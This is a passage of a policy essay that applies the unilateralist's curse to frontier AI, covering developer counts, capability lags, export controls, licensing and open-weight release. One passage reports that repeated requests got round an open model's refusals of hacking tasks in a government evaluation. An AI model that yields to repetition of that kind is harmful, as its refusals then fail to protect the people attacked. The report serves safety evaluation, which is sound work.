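Many experts shared his forecast. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, says that germline editing became inevitable in 2015, when researchers first used CRISPR on human embryos. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) says of the scientist who did this that "it could have been anyone". *Jiankui He* (Getz, Dellaire and Baylis, 2018) reports that Sam Sternberg, another CRISPR researcher, had long expected someone to rush to be first but was shocked by how quickly it happened.

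More than six years after He Jiankui's experiment, Connolly (2025) wrote in *‘They don’t want me to rise again’* that nobody else in history could say they had created gene-edited people. So even if the step was inevitable, no second scientist was about to take it, at least openly. But what happened to He may have deterred others. The Center for Genetics and Society records that he received three years in jail and a fine of three million yuan, and China also tightened its rules. If he had held back, another scientist might have gone ahead without that warning.

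The story also includes a second unilateralist situation, in which any one of the sixty could have exposed the experiment but none did. The experiment became public only when a reporter found He Jiankui's own entry in a register of clinical trials. Some of the sixty learned of it too late to prevent the pregnancy, but others knew of his plans well before. Porteus told the Associated Press that he had assumed He Jiankui would not proceed, and that in retrospect "I could have raised a hue and cry". Their silence is evidence against the claim that when many people are able to act, one of them almost certainly will.

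### Joseph Rotblat's fear of a German bomb

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery, and some of them may also have kept quiet. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues in Britain because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb.

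Rotblat still considered the bomb a threat to mankind, but he thought it would be worse if Germany had one and its enemies didn't. Many AI developers now reason in a similar way about their rivals. Rotblat's decision to work on the bomb depended on how likely Germany was to succeed and how much more safely his own side would behave. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it.

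Rotblat's decision was still not foolish. Germany had excellent physicists and did start a uranium project. The project never came close to producing a weapon, but Rotblat had no good way of knowing that in 1939, and if he had been right about Germany, silence could have been disastrous.

Bostrom and colleagues credit Rotblat with triggering the British bomb project single-handedly, which probably overstates his part. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb could work, and it persuaded British officials to take the idea seriously. Britain would very likely have begun without Rotblat. The assumption that someone else would go ahead was therefore about right for Britain but too pessimistic about Germany, and it was the assumption about Germany that had changed his mind.

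### Two cases where people held back

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Many laboratories had reason to want to be first, but Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for the work. The research then resumed.

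The microbiologists' pause shows that a group of ambitious competitors can all wait, but they gave up only some months of research, so it doesn't show that people will abandon a valuable technology for good. It probably helped that they were few enough to know one another, that they decided jointly, and that they could expect the pause to end. Because they pooled their judgments before anyone acted, the most optimistic laboratory did not decide for the rest.

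The biologist David Baltimore helped to organise Asilomar, and in 2018 he co-chaired the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui defended his experiment. Baltimore told him that self-regulation by scientists had failed. One difference between the two episodes is that scientists asked each other for a halt in 1974, whereas in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui insisted that he had met them all.

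The historian Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the committee contributed to what happened by not saying clearly enough what was off limits. Richard Hynes, a committee member, replies that nothing in the report gave He Jiankui permission, and Alta Charo, another member, doubts that a moratorium would have stopped him. She may be right, given how many direct objections he ignored. But under a plain prohibition he could not have claimed to be following the rules, and some of the sixty people around him might have been less willing to stay quiet.

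Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and many people expected a human clone to follow. About thirty years later, no birth of a human clone has been confirmed. Several groups announced they were trying or had succeeded, but none produced convincing evidence. Mills (2018), in *What He said*, was at first sceptical of reports of gene-edited babies, partly because he remembered these episodes.

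Some of the restraint probably comes from law. Marchione points out that China had outlawed human cloning by 2018 but had not specifically outlawed gene editing. Cloning was also very unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and trying to clone people would probably have led to a series of failed pregnancies and sick children. The benefits were small too, because most couples who want a child have better options. Given these risks and small benefits, even an optimist may decide against human cloning.

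Human cloning is therefore a real problem for the claim that someone will soon build every feasible technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI offers its developers enormous rewards. It also may not be a case where everyone chose restraint. If the people who announced attempts were telling the truth, some actors tried and failed. Someone could also have succeeded in secret, although this becomes harder to believe as the years pass.

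### Have people who acted alone done more good than harm?

A critic of the curse could choose examples that make acting alone look better. When Robert Edwards announced the first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation in 1978, many people denounced him. He later won a Nobel Prize for the work, which has helped millions of people to have children. In 1980 the University of California, Los Angeles, sanctioned Martin Cline for trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without its approval. Gene therapy is now an established treatment.

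Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following the principle of conformity throughout history would have made the world better. Mavericks and dissidents often brought about what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of their contemporaries and institutions. In the 2013 version of their paper, they even acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to give up his work on whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

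*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online post, builds its case on this concession and adds examples such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It mainly argues that society already discourages people from acting alone. People like to conform and to stay loyal to their friends, institutions punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. The post argues that a general rule against acting alone would add another obstacle to progress. It says that people already understand the dangers in areas that need special caution, such as weapons, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to specific harms.

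The best example in favor of acting alone is Daniel Ellsberg's 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues say the documents revealed how hopeless the American military position was. Other people also had access to them, and most presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have expected to lose and kept silent.

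Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote could include people without access to the information, many of whom might have wanted to know what their government had concealed. The rule would then permit Ellsberg's leak, but it would also be much easier to misuse. The editors of The Progressive also believed they were acting for a public that secrecy had kept uninformed, and almost anyone who wants to leak something can imagine a public that would approve. The wider vote restrains people only if they honestly try to predict the result.

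A commenter on the post gives a better answer, which is that many of the officials who kept the papers secret were involved in the conduct the papers revealed. The model's assumption that everyone serves the common good therefore fails here, and the officials' silence was weak evidence that leaking would do harm. Even Ellsberg told Morland that the designs of nuclear weapons should stay secret.

Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that the historical record of unilateral action is as favourable as it looks. People may remember the acts that went well and forget the ones that went badly, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This is a good reason to distrust a list of remembered successes, but it doesn't show that unilateral acts did more harm than good overall. If nine people acting alone each do 1 unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, people may remember only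 the tenth, but the net effect is still 11 units of good.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also replies that the curse may have helped in the past because it offset a different fault, too much deference. Scholars who lived under a powerful Church were probably much too deferential, so a push towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of deference. Since the Enlightenment that deference has weakened, and scientists now win honours for being original and first. The same push could therefore do more harm today.

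The post disagrees, arguing that pressures to conform are as permanent as human nature. The gene-editing case partly supports both views. He Jiankui worked in a field that rewards being first, and the disapproval of senior colleagues did not stop him. But the people who knew about his experiment did not expose it, which suggests that loyalty and caution still deter whistleblowers. A person deciding whether to act alone should consider the pressures on that particular act. A developer rushing out a new AI model stands to gain money and prestige, while an employee who reveals a danger in that model may risk a career.

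Another commenter objects that the past is a poor guide because the stakes have changed. If one person had not invented the machine gun, somebody else would have done so slightly later, and the world would have been much the same. But some new technologies could do irreversible damage. A good record of lone inventors would then be little comfort, just as seventy years of harmless rabbits didn't help Austin predict what the wild ones would do.

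### The cases that nobody recorded

These six cases can't show how often somebody proceeds when many people could, because they aren't a random sample of such situations. Bostrom and colleagues picked four to illustrate their argument, and the other two are well known because they caused public controversy.

The missing cases are probably not a representative sample either. Someone who releases rabbits or edits an embryo leaves evidence, while someone who considers it and decides against it usually leaves none and has little reason to publicise the idea. Historians know about Rotblat's silence in 1939 because he later described it. If the war had not changed his mind and he had never written about it, his silence would have left no trace. A survey of famous cases will therefore tend to make restraint look rarer than it is.

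The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only disasters that people survived and could not include a unilateral act that destroyed civilisation. This hardly matters for most risks, but it means that the record is not evidence that the worst outcomes are unlikely.

Most of these projects also needed few resources. Austin needed a shipment of rabbits, and Morland needed six months and some travel. Training a frontier AI model takes far more money, equipment and staff, and a developer can't easily do it unnoticed. The closest parallel in AI is a decision to publish a model's weights or the method for making the model.

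## How many developers can build frontier AI, and whether the number can be cut

Training a frontier AI model is so expensive that the number of actors able to do it, N in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, is small enough to estimate. The number depends on what the actors would have to do. Only a few companies could train a model this winter that beats every existing one. About a dozen could probably match today's best public models within a year or so. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models that some of these companies publish.

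### Counting the developers

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives the narrowest count, saying that only OpenAI and Anthropic "are setting the pace", although hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a wider count in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It lists the five developers that probably have the most computing power, or compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It warns that these five don't necessarily have the best models. In May it thought Google DeepMind was behind the top two at programming but still competing, while Meta was spending heavily to catch up. xAI was expanding one data centre but had agreed to rent another to Anthropic.

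The closest followers are mostly Chinese. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A sixth company, Moonshot AI, had just released its Kimi K3 model. Alibaba also builds strong models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) observed in late 2025 that more companies were joining China's leading developers.

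| What the actor can do | Who, in late 2026 | N | Chance that at least one wrongly proceeds (V* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pace | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 | 29.2% |
| Train models with comparable resources | The two above, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 | 57.8% |
| Reach today's public frontier after a delay | The five above, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | 12 | 87.4% |
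| Run or alter a published model | Anyone with the hardware | No fixed limit | Approaches 100% |

The percentages assume independent errors, so they probably overstate the risk among companies that share staff, methods and evidence. Someone could also reasonably add a few names to the list of twelve or remove a few. But for the decision to train a model more capable than any that exists, N is probably between two and five.

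### How far behind the others are

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Independent measurements support the first figure. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that a gap of 8 points on this index corresponded to a lag of about four months, so 2 points may represent about one month.

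For Chinese models, the measurements mostly fall at the low end of Amodei's range or below it. Some of them compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons overlap heavily because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The table includes results from Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* and from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

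| Period or date | Models compared with the frontier | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
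| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two government institutes reached different figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it about as good as a model released five months earlier. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than a model released seven months before it that had not been the best of its time. Followers may catch up sooner on short tasks than on long ones, although AISI considers its evidence from simulated attacks weaker because it ran fewer of them.

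Reports from the autumn also disagree about whether the gap is closing. In October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had come within 3 points of the best American model on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the gap could be as long as nine months.

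A model with a good overall score can also be weak in one dangerous skill. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered, among other things, how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

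All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. In December, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the newest, from November, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The real American lead is therefore probably longer than the public one, unless Chinese developers are also holding back much stronger models.

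### What a newcomer would need

A newcomer needs chips, money, skilled staff and knowledge of the methods, or else a way to get hold of a finished model.

The world has enough AI chips for several more companies of OpenAI's size, but a newcomer would have to outbid the chips' current users. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the total. The rest ran cloud services, recommendation systems and much else. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

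A single training run needs surprisingly little of a developer's computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40% of that speed, about 32,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in three months. That is 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. However, a commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

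Developers need far more chips than this because they have to run experiments to find out what works before the final training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that experiments account for most of the compute spending at AI companies, including smaller Chinese ones such as MiniMax. A newcomer that already knew the right methods could skip many of these experiments and would therefore need fewer chips.

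That knowledge spreads quickly. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. But they move to the leading companies as well as away from them, and the richest companies can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

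A follower can also train a model on answers from a better one, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to transfer useful abilities. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

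A group that steals a model's weights, or downloads published ones, needs none of this. It still couldn't train the next model, so theft and publication increase the number of groups that can misuse AI much more than the number that can advance the frontier.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the saving at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Each year, therefore, more organisations can afford to build a model as capable as today's best.

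A simple calculation shows how long a follower might need. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, better methods make training E times more efficient each year, and the follower's compute grows G times a year. The follower can then match the leader's present level after this many years:

t = ln(R) / ln(E × G)

Epoch AI considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, so R is 10. Such a developer would need about 15 months if E is 6 and its own compute doesn't grow. It would need just under 10 months if its compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, and less than 5 if distillation also reduced the effective gap from 10 to 3. These figures are rough, but they are close to the measured delays.

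The yearly saving may be larger for followers than for leaders. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold reduction for followers. One commenter objects that the estimate includes models such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Matching such a model with less compute is easier than doing the same for an efficient one, so the 60-fold figure may not apply to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

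While the follower catches up, the leader moves further ahead by using the same better methods with more chips. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two companies began with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. The number of actors able to push the frontier forward could then stay the same or fall, even as more become able to reach any fixed level of capability.

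The gap can widen or narrow. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which one company makes an advance and gets ahead, then others work out how and catch up. Leaders may also pull away by using their best models for research before anyone else can. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

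### What a smaller number would achieve

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, cutting the number of developers from five to two reduces the chance of a mistaken launch from 57.8% to 29.2% when the project's true value, V*, is −1. Cutting it to one leaves a risk of 15.9%, because a sole developer can misjudge the project too. Having fewer developers also makes it more likely that nobody launches a good project. Two developers would both decline a project worth +1 about 2.5% of the time, while five would almost never all decline it.

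The risk also depends on which developers remain. The 29.2% figure is for a random pair, which would include the most optimistic of the five developers only 40% of the time. But optimists have the most reason to keep spending when others give up. If the most optimistic developer always remains, the risk stays at 57.8% however many of the others leave. A policy that reduces the number of developers by making AI more expensive could therefore reduce the risk much less than it does in the model.

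### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. At best, this would keep the Chinese companies too far behind to matter and cut the number of capable actors from a dozen to about five, since it can't reduce the number of American developers.

So far, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers without stopping them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Even so, Epoch AI wrote in April that Chinese models had not fallen far behind. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the controls and because China would struggle to expand its own chip production quickly. It was much less sure about the longer run.

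The formula for catching up suggests why even strict controls might add only a few months to a follower's delay. If methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's compute triples each year, doubling the leader's compute advantage from 10 times to 20 times adds less than three months. Slowing the growth of the follower's compute would delay the follower more. If that compute grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need over 12 months to catch up instead of just under 10.

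The controls also leave China some access to advanced chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and the United States has allowed some sales of the powerful H200 chip to China.

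Chips are only part of what Chinese developers get from America. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and other routes. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and be relatively easy to fix. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports that in July Anthropic blamed distillation for closing the gap and called for tighter export controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but it may still be right about the cause.

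### Licences above a compute threshold

Under a licensing system, developers would need a government permit to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. The government could directly reduce N within its own borders by granting few permits. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require safety frameworks, a much weaker requirement, so there is little direct evidence of how licensing would work for frontier AI.

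Amodei has similarly proposed that governments be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland agrees, although he expects disputed judgment calls because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He still thinks this would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

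A regulator of this kind could help even without reducing the number of developers. Suppose that five developers can apply for a permit, and the regulator judges each project as accurately as any one of them, with an independent error. A project worth −1 then goes ahead only if the regulator and at least one developer both misjudge it, which happens 9.2% of the time, less often than with a single unregulated developer. The regulator would also wrongly block 15.9% of projects worth +1. If it relied on the developers' own tests, it would tend to share their mistakes and protect less.

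Choosing the threshold is harder. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models. He says relying on it has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

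Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would not work for long. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold at that rate to cover models of the same ability, and each reduction would cover more developers whose work is mostly harmless. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough.

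McCandlish suggests that rules should also be based on what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Lifland prefers to limit the total compute companies use for AI research and development. This limit would be harder to evade by shrinking one training run, because it would also cover experiments. But it would still depend on governments finding the chips, and a fixed limit would allow more progress each year as methods improved.

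### Theft, copying and open release

Better security for a model's weights would stop thieves from immediately gaining its capabilities. The RAND standard that Anthropic's policy mentions shows how hard this is. Even perfect security would keep a capability exclusive only until a rival trained a similar model, which usually seems to take less than a year.

Companies can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers, but they then lose sales and the public loses access to useful models. A smaller copy tends to lose some of the original's abilities, so distillation may never let followers catch up with the leader. But it can get them to a dangerous level sooner.

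Limits on publishing weights would have a larger effect on the number of people who can misuse a model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got round the refusals. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with this model, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which got further. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor how people use it or restore safeguards they remove.

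Publishing weights is itself a unilateralist situation. If six developers have comparable models and one publishes, the other five can't keep the capability private. If the developers make independent errors in judging the value of publishing, and its true value is −1, there is a 64.5% chance that at least one of the six would publish. An American ban would leave the Chinese developers free to publish. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk doesn't appear to cover open models.

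Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its own. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. They disagree partly about timing. If defenders get a closed model several months before attackers get an open equivalent, they can use that time to fix their systems. A limit on open release would be most useful if it gave them longer to do so.

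Developers sometimes change their minds about publishing their models. Epoch AI notes that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving the other way. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later reportedly considered closing its own. Policies that made publishing less profitable could therefore reduce the number of developers who do it, even without a ban.

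### One joint project

If all the capable developers merged their work into a single project, N would be one, but the merger alone would still leave the 15.9% risk of a sole decider.

A joint project could do better if its members pooled what they knew. Suppose five teams each estimate the value of a project worth −1 and act on the average. If their errors are independent, they wrongly proceed 1.3% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they do so 9.8% of the time. The joint project would lose this advantage if one leader's opinion decided the outcome, or if the teams stopped disagreeing openly once they had the same employer.

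Such a project would also have to include every capable actor or stay ahead of those it left out. After the Manhattan Project, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, and Soviet spies inside the project helped end its monopoly. An American AI project would start with a public lead over China of less than a year. It might lengthen that lead by combining the chips of several companies, but Chinese developers would probably respond with a larger effort of their own. A project that included China would avoid this problem, but it would need more trust than the two governments have shown so far.

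### Who would be left in charge?

Reducing the number of developers concentrates power in those that remain. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) makes this objection to a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under the plan, the companies most concerned about safety would build as long a lead as they could. They would then pause just before their AI became dangerously superintelligent, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies caught up.

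Vitalik, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, believes people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander's plan fails this test, because almost every developer can think of itself as the responsible one, and then they would all race. Vitalik also sympathises with people who don't want a small group in one country to decide who may share in a technology as important as the industrial revolution.

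Alexander's side can reply that a long lead gives careful developers time to work on safety, which they wouldn't have in a close race among twelve. This is true if the leaders are more careful and do stop. But a small group that is neither more careful nor willing to stop is hard to correct. It may also put its own interests first, and a lack of rivals would not prevent it from pursuing a harmful project.

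Governments could limit the number of developers without giving those developers all the power. They could license only a few companies to train frontier models, require them to sell access on fair terms, and let courts review the regulator's decisions. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't act secretly or arbitrarily. These safeguards would work mainly within one country, and would do little to reassure people in China or any other country without a licensed developer.

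Expecting a limit on the number of developers could also intensify the race before the limit takes effect. If companies expect a government to license only the two leaders, each has a reason to hurry to become one of them. Suppose five companies have an equal chance of getting one of two licences, each worth $100 billion. Each company can expect $40 billion on average, and would spend a lot, or skip some safety work, to improve its chances. Countries face a similar incentive, and a country that can't buy foreign chips has more reason to make its own.

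The rules for choosing who remains can reduce this incentive. A government could award licences for good safety practices and security, with no advantage for finishing a model first. It could also limit how much compute each licensed company used, so that a licence would not lead to dominance. The members of a joint project could agree on their shares before it started, so they would gain less by racing beforehand. A company might still race in the hope of bargaining for a larger share, so the agreement would have to come early, while nobody was sure who would win.

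If safety work takes a long time, no American licensing system or joint project can be enough on its own. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, while the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He thinks having fewer American developers might make a slowdown easier to organise at home, but the United States would probably still need China's cooperation to make it last.

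## Whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

Licences, export controls and joint projects all need governments to act, but a developer that thinks the danger is too great can hold back on its own. The usual objection is that this would achieve nothing, because a rival would take its place.

If others would build the same system anyway, a developer's choice affects only when the system arrives, how carefully it is built, and who leads. If nobody else would, the developer's choice determines whether the system gets built at all. But in that case everyone else who could have built it has declined, so under the unilateralist's curse, a developer still inclined to go ahead has probably overestimated the system's value.

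A developer whose restraint would stop the project therefore needs to be right that the project is good. If others would build it anyway, the developer instead needs to be right that the world is better off with that developer in the race. It has reasons to distrust its own judgment on both questions.

Even a developer that can't prevent a technology may do a lot of good by delaying it. In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens and how people use the time.

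### Glover and the spare bandit

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He discussed people who do something they admit is harmful, such as developing weapons, and justify it by saying that someone else would do it if they refused. He also considered the separate excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

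Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who come to a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total harm.

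If one of these bandits stayed at home, every villager would keep one more bean. But if a spare bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, staying at home would save no beans. A developer that says "someone else will" is making the factual claim that there is a spare bandit. That claim may be only partly true, because the spare might turn up late, take fewer beans, or lose his nerve when he sees somebody refuse.

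Some people would refuse even if someone else were certain to take their place. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover thought consequences mattered too much for anyone to follow this principle regardless of the harm to others. AI developers and their critics were divided over the same question in the autumn of 2026.

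### What one withdrawal is worth

The model of Bostrom and colleagues can show how replaceable an actor is. If one of the N actors withdraws before anyone has studied the project, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls by:

[1 − (1 − p)^N] − [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)] = p(1 − p)^(N−1)

This is the chance that the actor would have gone ahead while all the others declined. The figures below again use a true value of −1, for which p is 15.9%.

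If an actor that has already studied the project and likes it goes ahead, the project is certain to happen. If it holds back, the project still happens unless all the others decline, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Its restraint therefore lowers the chance of the project happening by that amount.

| Actors (N) | Chance that at least one proceeds | Fall if one withdraws before deciding | Fall if one that wants to proceed holds back |
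|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2% | 13.3 points | 84.1 points |
| 5 | 57.8% | 7.9 points | 50.1 points |
| 12 | 87.4% | 2.4 points | 15.0 points |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0.6 points | 3.8 points |

When an actor wants to go ahead, its restraint prevents the mistake half the time if there are five actors, but almost never if there are twenty. Even a small reduction in risk can be worthwhile when the harm is great. If a project would kill a million people, lowering the chance that it goes ahead by 0.6 percentage points saves about 6,000 lives on average.

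One actor's withdrawal changes the outcome much less when the project is good. If the true value is +1, each of five actors has an 84.1% chance of going ahead, and one withdrawal lowers the chance that somebody does by only 0.05 percentage points. "Someone else will" is therefore much more accurate for good projects than for bad ones, at least when it doesn't matter who carries them out. An actor that doesn't know whether a project is good loses little by holding back, since others will almost certainly carry it out if it is.

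These figures change if the actors' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, an actor that wants to proceed but holds back prevents the mistake about 26% of the time in a group of five, instead of 50%, because whatever misled it has probably misled another actor too. In a group of twenty, the figure rises slightly, from 3.8% to about 5%.

The formula also assumes that no actor has decided yet. In late 2026 several companies are already training frontier models, so no single company can prevent that by withdrawing. The formula is more useful for steps that nobody has taken yet, such as publishing the weights of a far more capable model or letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision.

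### When developers influence one another

A withdrawal can also change what the remaining developers do. If each of them now has a chance p′ of going ahead, the overall chance becomes:

1 − (1 − p′)^(N−1)

Suppose one of five developers withdraws and the other four become more cautious, so each one's chance of going ahead falls from 15.9% to 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 57.8% to 34.4%, about three times the reduction from the withdrawal alone. But if the others become bolder and each one's chance rises above 19.4%, the withdrawal makes a harmful launch more likely. The result depends on a fairly small change in the others' behaviour, and a developer can easily guess wrong about its direction.

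A withdrawal might embolden rivals because they could hire the developer's staff, win its customers and rent its chips. It might also calm them by easing the pressure to keep up. Rivals could also learn from it, since seeing a comparable developer shelve a finished model, and reading its reasons, should lower their own estimates of a similar model's value.

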